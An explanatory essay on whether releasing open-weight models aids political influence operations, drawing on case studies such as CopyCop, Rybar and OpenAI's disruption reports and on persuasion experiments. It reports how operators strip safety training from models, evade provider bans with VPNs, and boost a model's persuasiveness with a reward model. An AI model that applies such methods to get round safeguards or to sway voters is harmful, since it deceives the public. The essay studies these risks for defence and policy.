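# Open release of capable AI models and society's resilience to influence operations

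## Open models, influence operations and the question of resilience

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. A developer who releases one can no longer control who uses it or for what, and cannot take it back. One of the oldest worries about such releases is that they give people who run influence operations a cheap source of fluent writing. Influence operations are organised and often covert efforts to change what a population believes or does politically. The harm presumably depends on how good the model is. It may also depend on societal resilience, which includes how quickly a society's platforms and journalists spot a campaign and how well its institutions carry on after a successful deception. Some researchers and developers now want resilience to count in decisions about whether, when and in what form to release a model.

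### What releasing the weights means

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the predictions become good. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights file and a large enough computer can run the model. Although training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, copying its weights costs almost nothing.

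Developers give different degrees of access to their models. They keep some for internal use and open others to the public only through an app or an interface that lets other software send requests, sometimes with an option for customers to adapt the model to their needs. These publicly available hosted models run on the provider's servers, so every request goes through the provider. Anthropic, for example, automatically screens queries to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. By contrast, users can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 and run the models without going through a provider.

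People often call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach licences that forbid certain uses. These licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite licence terms that prohibited it. For misuse, the important question is whether people can get the weights at all.

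*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run locally, the developer's inability to withdraw access, and weak monitoring. Customisation usually means fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and someone else can use the same method to undo the training that makes a model refuse to write propaganda or malware.

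The inability to withdraw access deserves more attention than the rest because it makes a release irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain usable. The developer also cannot repair a flaw for everyone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users overnight, whereas the publisher of open weights can only put out a new version and hope that people switch. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out.

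That gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait, since waiting leaves both options open, but not a decisive one. Delay keeps the model from everyone who would have put it to good use, and it achieves little if another developer publishes something equivalent in the meantime. The weights can also leak before the developer decides to publish them. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form in 2022, intending to publish the weights afterwards, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), they leaked after 12 days.

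### Influence operations, disinformation and misinformation

The terms misinformation, disinformation and influence operations overlap, and writers in this debate often use them interchangeably. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people spread without meaning to deceive, while disinformation is such content spread in order to deceive. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) made the same distinction and treated disinformation as one of several tactics within influence operations. The distinction matters in practice because someone who unknowingly forwards a false rumour and a state agency that planted it call for different responses. In a second paper that year, the Carnegie Endowment criticised European institutions for using "disinformation" to cover both.

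*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, whoever runs it and whether or not its message is true. The aim may be to persuade people, to rouse those who already agree, or to distract from an awkward story. The operators may be domestic as well as foreign. In 2020, for example, Facebook suspended fake personas that had posted polarising material about Brazilian politics and were linked to Brazilian lawmakers and President Jair Bolsonaro.

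An episode in Houston in 2016 shows how little technology an influence operation can take. The Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-linked "troll farm" in St Petersburg, ran two Facebook pages that advertised opposing rallies outside the city's Islamic Da'wah Center at noon on 21 May. Heart of Texas, which promoted Texan secession, announced a rally to "Stop Islamification of Texas", and United Muslims of America advertised one to "Save Islamic Knowledge". People turned up for both, and the Texas Tribune (2017) reported that the encounter escalated into confrontation and verbal attacks. Nearly 15,000 people saw the adverts, according to PolitiFact. Business Insider reported that Senator Richard Burr put the cost of organising and promoting the two protests at about $200.

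The Houston operation deceived people mainly about who was inviting them. At $200, the price of writing the posts can hardly have been the obstacle. Anyone who claims that AI makes such operations worse therefore has to identify what a model adds to what operators could already do, which researchers call marginal risk.

### How the question arose

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. It was weak by present standards. It usually needed several attempts to produce a good passage, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. But it could produce a page of coherent prose on a familiar subject such as Brexit, which was new. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that the company feared: misleading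 news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake content on social media, spam and phishing. It also placed part of the burden on readers, who would have to become more sceptical of text they found online.

OpenAI immediately released a much smaller version of the model. In May it called its approach "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models step by step so that people could study each one and discuss its effects before the next arrived. The first version had 124 million parameters, the May version 355 million and the August version 774 million (OpenAI originally counted them as 117, 345 and 762 million). The full model followed in November. In the meantime, the company shared the larger versions with partners in AI and security who were working on society's preparedness for such systems. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), staged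 release was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

The EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, though it left open whether withholding the model was right. OpenAI itself acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce the work. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a comparable model, GROVER, and also held back its large versions at first. Other groups did release their models, and by November some larger than GPT-2 were already public. OpenAI still completed its release schedule, to give the field a complete test case.

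What did the nine months yield? With the final release OpenAI reported that:

- People surveyed by Cornell University researchers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.
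- There was "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The last finding is weaker than it sounds, as OpenAI partly conceded when it added that it could not be aware of all threats. Nine quiet months with a model that lost coherence after a page or so are little evidence about its successors. More importantly for resilience, nobody appears to have checked whether society adapted in the time OpenAI had given it. Apart from the detector, none of the findings OpenAI listed bears on whether readers, platforms or governments were better prepared in November than in February.

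The other founding document is a January 2023 study by Goldstein and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It grew out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists, and its forecasts reflect that time, when only a few firms and governments had top-tier models. The team expected language models to attract more propagandists by lowering costs, to make campaigns easier to scale, and to make the text harder to detect, because a model can reword a message endlessly, whereas human operators had tended to copy and paste.

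Their breakdown of the problem proved more durable than their forecasts. A propagandist needs four things to use a language model, and each is a point where someone could intervene.

| Stage | What the propagandist needs | Example of a countermeasure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design and construction | A model that writes realistic text | Build models whose output is easier to detect | Technically hard, and operators can switch to another model |
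| Model access | Reliable access to such a model | Stricter usage rules and new norms on release | Needs agreement among providers and does not reach models already public |
| Content dissemination | A way to spread the text | Platforms require proof that a real person is posting | Determined operators can often cheat the tests |
| Belief formation | An audience open to influence | Media literacy campaigns | May reduce trust in genuine content too |

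The team judged each countermeasure on technical feasibility, social feasibility, the risk of side effects, and likely impact. None did well on all four, so they concluded that there is no "silver bullet". They also warned that measures to reduce the supply of misleading content are only partial solutions while demand for it remains.

Deciding whether to release a model's weights is an intervention at the second stage in the table. Once a capable model is public, nobody can intervene at that stage for that model again, and measures at the first stage offer little protection because users can train away much of what the developer built in. The remaining protection has to come from platforms, institutions and the audience, at the last two stages. However, Goldstein and colleagues deliberately left out measures that would limit the damage after a campaign has changed people's minds.

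### What openness is good for

Publishing weights poses a dilemma because it brings benefits as well as risks. Tse and colleagues sort the benefits into four groups in a framework produced jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Z.AI has a stake in the matter because it publishes its own models' weights, but the list closely matches what academic authors had already set out.

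Open weights let outsiders audit a model for bugs and biases, and test whether it behaves as its developer claims, without asking permission. They also support research. Much work on how models function internally requires the weights, and a scientist can repeat an experiment years later on a model that no company can retire. For both auditing and research, Kapoor and colleagues caution that weights alone do not reveal what data went into a model, and that data is needed to trace where its biases come from. Research on open models can still help defend against propaganda. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, one reason it gave was to help others detect the model's output.

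Local control means that a clinic or a bank can use a model without sending confidential records to another company, and that speakers of a small language can adapt a model when no large developer would do it for them. Alex Gladstein, who works with activists through the Human Rights Foundation, makes a political argument for local control in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model leaves a record on a company's servers, where a government may demand it or a spy may steal it, but she can avoid this by running a model on her own laptop. Gladstein writes as an advocate, and he admits that models small enough to run on a phone are still too weak to serve as the personal assistants activists need. His argument is serious, but it is uncomfortable for both sides of the debate because troll farms benefit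 from the same privacy as dissidents.

The last benefit is a wider distribution of power. If only a handful of companies can run capable models, those companies decide for everyone what the models will and will not do. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing this concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

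### Where resilience comes in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a resilient society as one that can resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. For influence operations, resisting might mean that a fake campaign persuades few people, and absorbing might mean that an election still runs smoothly despite the campaign. Recovery would include correcting the false beliefs that took hold, a step that Goldstein and colleagues set aside, and adaptation would make the country harder to fool next time. The report describes current efforts to build resilience, across all AI risks, as uneven and largely untested.

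*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that open models will spread widely whatever anyone does, so awareness of their risks and resilience to them become critical. A more demanding position would make resilience part of the release decision, so that a developer might publish a model if societies were resilient enough and hold it back if they were not. That position depends on whether the risk of a release varies with the resilience of the societies that receive it, and whether anyone can measure that resilience well enough to act on the result. It also depends on whether a society can become more resilient between when a capability first appears in the leading models and when it reaches a model that anyone can download.

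## What published weights add to an influence operation

Influence operators have to choose a target and a message, produce the content, run the accounts or websites that carry it, get it in front of an audience, and report the results to whoever is paying. Both hosted and open-weight language models can help with most of these jobs. Open weights matter when a provider would have refused a request, noticed a pattern of misuse or closed an account, or when the operator wants to alter the model.

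### The work of an operation, stage by stage

A refusal from a hosted model may do little to stop a plan. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user returned at the end of the month for help polishing a status report, which described a campaign that used five of the six elements in the original request. OpenAI then found the campaign's hashtag and memes online, apparently made without its models. An open-weight model stripped of its safeguards would have given the advice, but the user's request already contained most of the plan. The user also claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on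 their own machines, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

Open weights help more with producing content. An operator can fine-tune the model on a government's own news coverage, or on a language that the original handles badly. The operator can also switch off labelling features, such as the hidden statistical marks that providers can add so that others can recognise a model's output, because anyone who runs the weights also controls the software around them. Kapoor and colleagues recount that users of Stable Diffusion similarly found it easy to get round the filters that Stability AI had added to block pornographic images.

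The low running cost of published weights is less of an advantage than it may seem, because text from hosted models is also nearly free. One commercial service that sells access to models without safeguards charges $0.20 per million input tokens (word fragments), according to 10a Labs' survey of such models, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). At that price, feeding in 750 news articles of 1,000 words each costs about 20 cents, plus a separate charge for the rewritten versions. Some operators hardly need a model for their articles. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) that it had banned Russian accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community. The institute's website carried old articles and articles under the wrong authors' names, including one apparently copied from Cambridge University Press.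 OpenAI's models had produced the social media promotion but none of the website's content, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

Running fake accounts takes more labour than writing articles. The drafts that the Chinese user gave ChatGPT mentioned 300 operators in a single province. A provider can see when one customer generates batches of comments for several accounts to post, and OpenAI used this clue to connect apparently unrelated accounts with Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. Providers lose this clue when the operator uses a local model. Social media companies can still see when accounts were created and whether they post in step, regardless of how the posts were written. The Chinese user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. A model that could run convincing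 accounts unattended would probably change this stage more than one that wrote better prose, because it would replace staff.

Having a model's weights does not help an operator get posts in front of readers. OpenAI's report on the Rybar case gives a small example. An operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most-read tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-read had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The Chinese operators also struggled to reach readers, on a larger scale. One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo had already told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation but not with distribution, which he considered the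 main obstacle.

Operators also have to report progress to their superiors, and using a hosted model to do so can expose them. OpenAI learned from the Chinese user's status reports about tactics that no outsider could have seen on social media, such as posing as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. Any reasonably good local model could have polished those reports without OpenAI seeing them.

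### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Most people who want an open-weight model that never refuses can download one whose safety training others have already removed.

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts had published models with safeguards removed, and 61% of them had published only one, but three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed versions. Excluding compressed versions, the number of new models with safeguards removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after November 2025, when removing safeguards became much easier to automate.

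Removal is difficult because if Hugging Face deletes an original, the repackaged versions remain under other accounts and on other sites. The repackaging is concentrated in three accounts, which a host could act against more easily than a thousand. The second-largest repackager and its 936 versions have disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, but copies saved elsewhere remain.

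Removing the safeguards can be very effective. The commercial service mentioned above commissioned a modified model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of the requests in the company's own test. But refusals were never much of a barrier to propaganda, because a request to rewrite a news article in a more critical tone looks like ordinary office work, unlike a request for a bomb recipe. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but it wrote tweets for Rybar and edited the Chinese user's status reports.

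10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects built on the modified models and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Most of these were tools for hacking, fraud or malware. Propaganda is not among the main uses it lists, but this is only weakly reassuring, because the largest group is general-purpose chatbots, which can also write propaganda, and a state agency would have no reason to publish its software.

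### CopyCop, an operation that runs its own models

The best-documented influence operation to use open weights is CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, a Russian network of fake news websites. John Mark Dougan, an American who lives in Moscow, very likely runs it. He has support from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future counted over 300 new sites between January and September 2025, including 94 aimed at Germany's federal election, at least 141 posing as French news outlets and 35 designed for American readers. The network also began to publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

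Staff at the Center, and sometimes Dougan, likely prepare the stories on the sites that are meant to do damage, using deepfake videos, forged documents and interviews with invented whistleblowers. A language model produces the rest of the content by rewriting articles from real news outlets, so that each site already looks like a working newspaper when a planted story is published. By the time of the report, 29 of the 35 American sites had published only rewritten news.

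Dougan had tried Western models, but at a round table in Moscow in January 2025 he complained that there were still "no very good models" for spreading Russian news and called for models trained from a Russian perspective. He also said that he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. By September, Recorded Future had concluded that CopyCop was very likely running modified copies of Llama 3 on its own servers instead of relying on Western AI services. The Washington Post had reported much the same earlier, and both it and the US Treasury have said that the GRU pays for the servers.

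The evidence for self-hosting is circumstantial but varied. Investigators found that a web address linked to Dougan hosted a login page for a program commonly used to chat with local models. In a French television interview, he showed code that starts such a model, and he said he did not use commercial services. The evidence for a particular model is weaker. It rests partly on a stray passage in a published article that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. That is close to the March 2023 cutoff of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but models often get their own cutoff dates wrong.

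Running its own model freed CopyCop from the risk of bans but somewhat reduced the quality of its articles. One supposed exclusive about a coming Russian attack on Ukraine ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Other articles contained failed attempts at the data format the operators had asked for. Recorded Future blames the removal of safeguards, which can make a model worse at following instructions, but careless editing and the model's small size may explain the errors just as well. The errors helped investigators work out how the sites operated.

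Recorded Future measures CopyCop's reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-step rating of how far an operation spreads. Its stories routinely reach category three, where they spread through several communities on several platforms, or category four, where mainstream media pick them up. They have occasionally reached category five. Recorded Future considers this a significant impact compared with other Russian networks, but it gives no total audience figure, and the scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

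It is also doubtful that CopyCop owes much of this reach to its language model. The stories that spread are the ones people prepare, and they spread because pro-Russian influencers share them. Two of these influencers used identical words to share accusations against Moldova's president within 20 minutes of each other. A closely connected Russian organisation had published the accusations. The rewritten articles support such stories by making the websites look genuine. They may also serve a purpose that audience figures don't measure. In January 2025 Dougan spoke openly of wanting to influence AI systems by filling the internet with pro-Russian text, which these systems may find in a search or absorb in training. This requires a large volume of cheap text but no human readers. Recorded Future warns of the danger but does not measure how far CopyCop has succeeded.

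### Two operations that relied on a hosted model

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that had used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. The two cases show what a provider can see when an operator uses the provider's model instead of running its own.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", was built around a research centre in Latin America that supposedly studied the region's Indian diaspora. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees did real research for the centre, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operators also spread fake leaks. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes an audio clip from May 2026 in which a supposed employee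 of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

The operators used ChatGPT to help write some of the fake documents and audio scripts, but mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports revealed more than propaganda would have because they covered wages, hiring and firing, from which OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled the research centre. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that this shed light on campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

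The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict in about a dozen outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, prepare pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments. The comments attracted little attention.

OpenAI's monitoring worked slowly. The first article under an invented Iranian byline appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the bans. Its restrictions were also easy to get around. The company does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the Russian operators hid their location with VPNs, and the Iranians did the same. Bans do not always last, either. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI reported that "Stop News", a Russian operation it had exposed in 2024, was back on ChatGPT a year later and was also making videos with other companies' AI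 tools.

| Operation | Models | Main known use of AI | Spread (Breakout Scale, 1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Very likely self-hosted Llama 3 without safeguards | Rewriting news to fill fake websites | Routinely 3 or 4, occasionally 5 |
| Campaign against Takaichi | ChatGPT for status reports; local open models claimed but unconfirmed | Reporting; AI-made memes from an unknown source | No rating; almost no engagement |
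| Rybar | ChatGPT | Posts, comments and translation | Top of 3 |
| Bogus Bylines | ChatGPT | Polishing articles, pitches to editors | 4 |
| Dark Clark | ChatGPT | Internal reports, some fake documents and scripts | 5 |

Nothing in these five cases suggests that operations using open weights spread further. Dark Clark was rated 5 with a hosted model that it used mostly for office work, while the campaign against Takaichi went almost unnoticed. Johnson reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above a 1 or 2. OpenAI found it striking how closely the two operations of October 2026 resembled complex operations from before the AI age.

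The cases in this comparison are far from a fair sample, though. OpenAI mostly finds operations that use its own service, and it has a commercial interest in showing that a hosted service catches wrongdoers. Server registrations and other traces exposed CopyCop. An operator that ran a model locally and left no such traces might appear in neither company's reports, so the evidence probably understates how many operations use open weights.

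### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues developed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, which they measure against closed models as well as older technology. It has six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
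3. Establish which defences already exist and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Musser (2023), the disinformation study they examined, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write and compared the cost of evading monitoring on closed models with the cost of using open ones. It did not establish whether there was demand for more propaganda, whether the propaganda worked, or what it cost to distribute. Kapoor and colleagues expected distribution to cost more than writing, because operators have to maintain accounts and keep them from being banned. They point out that these gaps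 leave the study unable to show on its own that open models increase the risk to society, though they do not make it wrong.

The known operators are mostly states or their contractors, and they have money. The GRU reportedly pays for CopyCop's servers, and the user behind Rybar's ChatGPT account drafted proposals for campaigns in Africa with budgets of up to $600,000 a year. Free weights save such operators a trivial sum, but also give them access to a model that nobody can cut off. A small group of domestic activists might gain more in skill and staff time, but there is much less evidence about these groups, perhaps because investigators look harder for foreign states.

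Influence operations were already a considerable risk well before language models, as the two rival protests in Houston in 2016 show. Operators had troll farms and stolen articles, and they could find sympathetic influencers. Defences that act on accounts, such as takedowns, work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text. Fact-checks and official denials also remain available. Monitoring by the model's provider is the defence that open weights remove completely.

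The case for a large marginal risk runs into difficulty at the fourth step. There is good evidence that at least one major operation uses open weights to produce cheap filler in more languages, but no comparable evidence that the weights have increased its audience, let alone its political effect. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question. Experiments on how well AI-written messages persuade people address part of that question, but they usually guarantee an audience that a real operator would have to find.

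New defences are possible, but they would work better against some operators than others. Platforms can improve at spotting coordinated behaviour, and open models can help to build detectors. Companies that host open models could in principle watch for abuse by operators who rent computing power, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, but not by an operator, such as the GRU, that used its own servers. Nearly everything above assumes that people still run the accounts and arrange the distribution. If open models take over that work, the estimate will have to change.

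Using the same framework, however, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. Users could fine-tune these models to depict a particular person and easily evade the safeguards, and the harm was already well documented. Unlike a propaganda post, which has usually failed if it reaches only a few people, a fake nude can ruin someone's life even if only their classmates see it.

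The framework by Kapoor and colleagues can inform a decision about whether to release a model, but it cannot settle it. They note that the framework does not compare the risks of release with its benefits or with the downsides of withholding the model, cannot account for unforeseen kinds of harm, and cannot make developers and platforms coordinate.

### Whether one more release matters

Defenders of open release often argue that propagandists already have adequate substitutes, so one more model changes little. This seems right for writing passable political text in a major language. CopyCop was apparently content with a small Llama 3 in 2025, when people could already download much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. Thousands of modified models are already in circulation, and withholding the next one does not remove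 them.

It is less convincing for other tasks. Dougan said in January 2025 that existing models were not good enough for his purposes, and the stray notes on his websites suggest that they still were not months later. A better open model could correct such mistakes, write better Swahili, or run accounts with less supervision. The Russian and Iranian operators of 2026 used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and accepted the risk of exposure, although open models were free. They may have been careless or found ChatGPT convenient, but they may also have found it better. If so, an open model of the same quality would remove their reason to use a service that can monitor them.

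If each developer uses only the previous release as the baseline for a new model, every release can look harmless while the total effect becomes large. Suppose each of ten releases makes operations 5% more effective than the one before. Together, they would make operations about 63% more effective. Comparing the newest model with a world that had no open models would capture the whole increase, but it would also attribute the effects of earlier releases to the latest developer. The framework permits either comparison, so analysts have to say which one they used. The narrower comparison is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release one model, but not for a government setting rules for all developers, because those rules affect the whole series of releases.

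The substitute argument also leaves out what defenders can see. If Dark Clark had used an open model that wrote internal reports exactly as well as ChatGPT, it would have gained no new ability, but OpenAI would never have read about the wages, the hiring and the fake research centre. Investigators would have had to rely on what was visible from outside, as they did with CopyCop. This can work, but it takes people with the time and skill to trace servers, compare accounts and check suspicious stories. Recorded Future notes that Russian operations face less scrutiny in some countries than in others.

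## How far AI-made political messages change minds and votes

Investigators can often count the people who saw an influence operation's posts, but they rarely know what those people then thought or did. People who see a message may not believe it, those who believe it may think no worse of the candidate it attacks, and those who think worse of the candidate may still vote the same way. An operation can also do harm without winning anyone over, by leaving people unsure whether elections are fair.

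On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections and the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the video's false claims, which gave those claims a more respectable source than an anonymous account. These events do not show how many Texans believed the accusation or changed their vote because of it.

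Experiments can fill part of the gap, because researchers decide who sees a message and can question people before and afterwards. But researchers cannot see how participants vote, so they measure opinions, voting intentions or small public acts such as signing a petition.

### What a conversation with a chatbot can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Grok 3 moved them 9.1 points. When the team contacted people again a month after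 they talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Most known influence operations publish posts and articles instead of holding conversations, so a better guide to their effect is the version of the experiment in which people only read a 200-word message. GPT-4.5's message moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation added another 3.6, according to the manuscript that Hackenburg and colleagues prepared for *Science*. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one in two American studies. Tailoring also made little difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, where giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, much less than the common fear of AI "microtargeting" would suggest.

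The number of factual claims mattered more. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, but they also made more mistakes. With the instructions to supply facts, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. One model told to invent information became no more persuasive, so the errors seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims, though a propagandist has no reason to remove them.

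The same experiments provide the most direct evidence on open-weight models. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 more persuasive. Fine-tuning them on about 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect, but adding a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion, did. Llama generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved without this method.

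Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on hosted models. Limited computing power is enough to run Llama, but the reward model was harder to obtain. The team made it by training GPT-4o, through OpenAI's service, on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions they had measured. A state agency could collect such data, but a small group probably could not, and would need somebody to publish a finished reward model. Fine-tuning, the method for which open weights are most useful, failed. Choosing among several replies did increase persuasion, and an operator can do that with a hosted model too, although the gain there was smaller, at 0.6 points.

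Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. Among models that companies had tuned for public use, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. By this estimate, withholding the weights of a much larger model would deny a propagandist a modest gain in persuasiveness, at least in conversations of this kind.

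### Voters during election campaigns

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than a preference for a well-known politician. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change such a preference during real campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned each of 2,306 Americans a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). They repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with 2,100, Scientific American reported. The models included GPT-4o and one from DeepSeek.

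*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages with a chatbot moved people in the United States by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on people who already liked the candidate. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, while opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew a great deal about both candidates. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people probably had settled views, also produced a double-digit effect.

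Someone can move from 20 to 24 on a scale and still vote for the other candidate, so a shift of 4 points does not mean that 4% of people switch sides. A more useful figure is the share of participants who reported a different voting intention afterwards. David Rand, a senior author, put this at about one in 25 in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. These participants were surveyed minutes after an argument, and nobody knows how many of them voted accordingly.

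Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so awareness alone did not protect them. But they had also agreed to listen.

### Newer models against campaign videos and human experts

Vargiu and Nai compare the results of Lin and colleagues with a realistic estimate for political advertising, which shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is unfair because viewers of real adverts are often looking at something else. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign videos in one experiment. In August 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on 12,988 people. Compared with a control group, talking to a chatbot raised support for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status by 20.3 percentage points, and watching a campaign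 video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points.

The chatbots had more time to make their case, with a median of 614 words, so the result reflects the two formats more than any difference between humans and machines. A second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people, found effects of 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Chen and colleagues could not confirm that instructions to supply information generally help. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive. The team measured opinions only immediately after the conversations.

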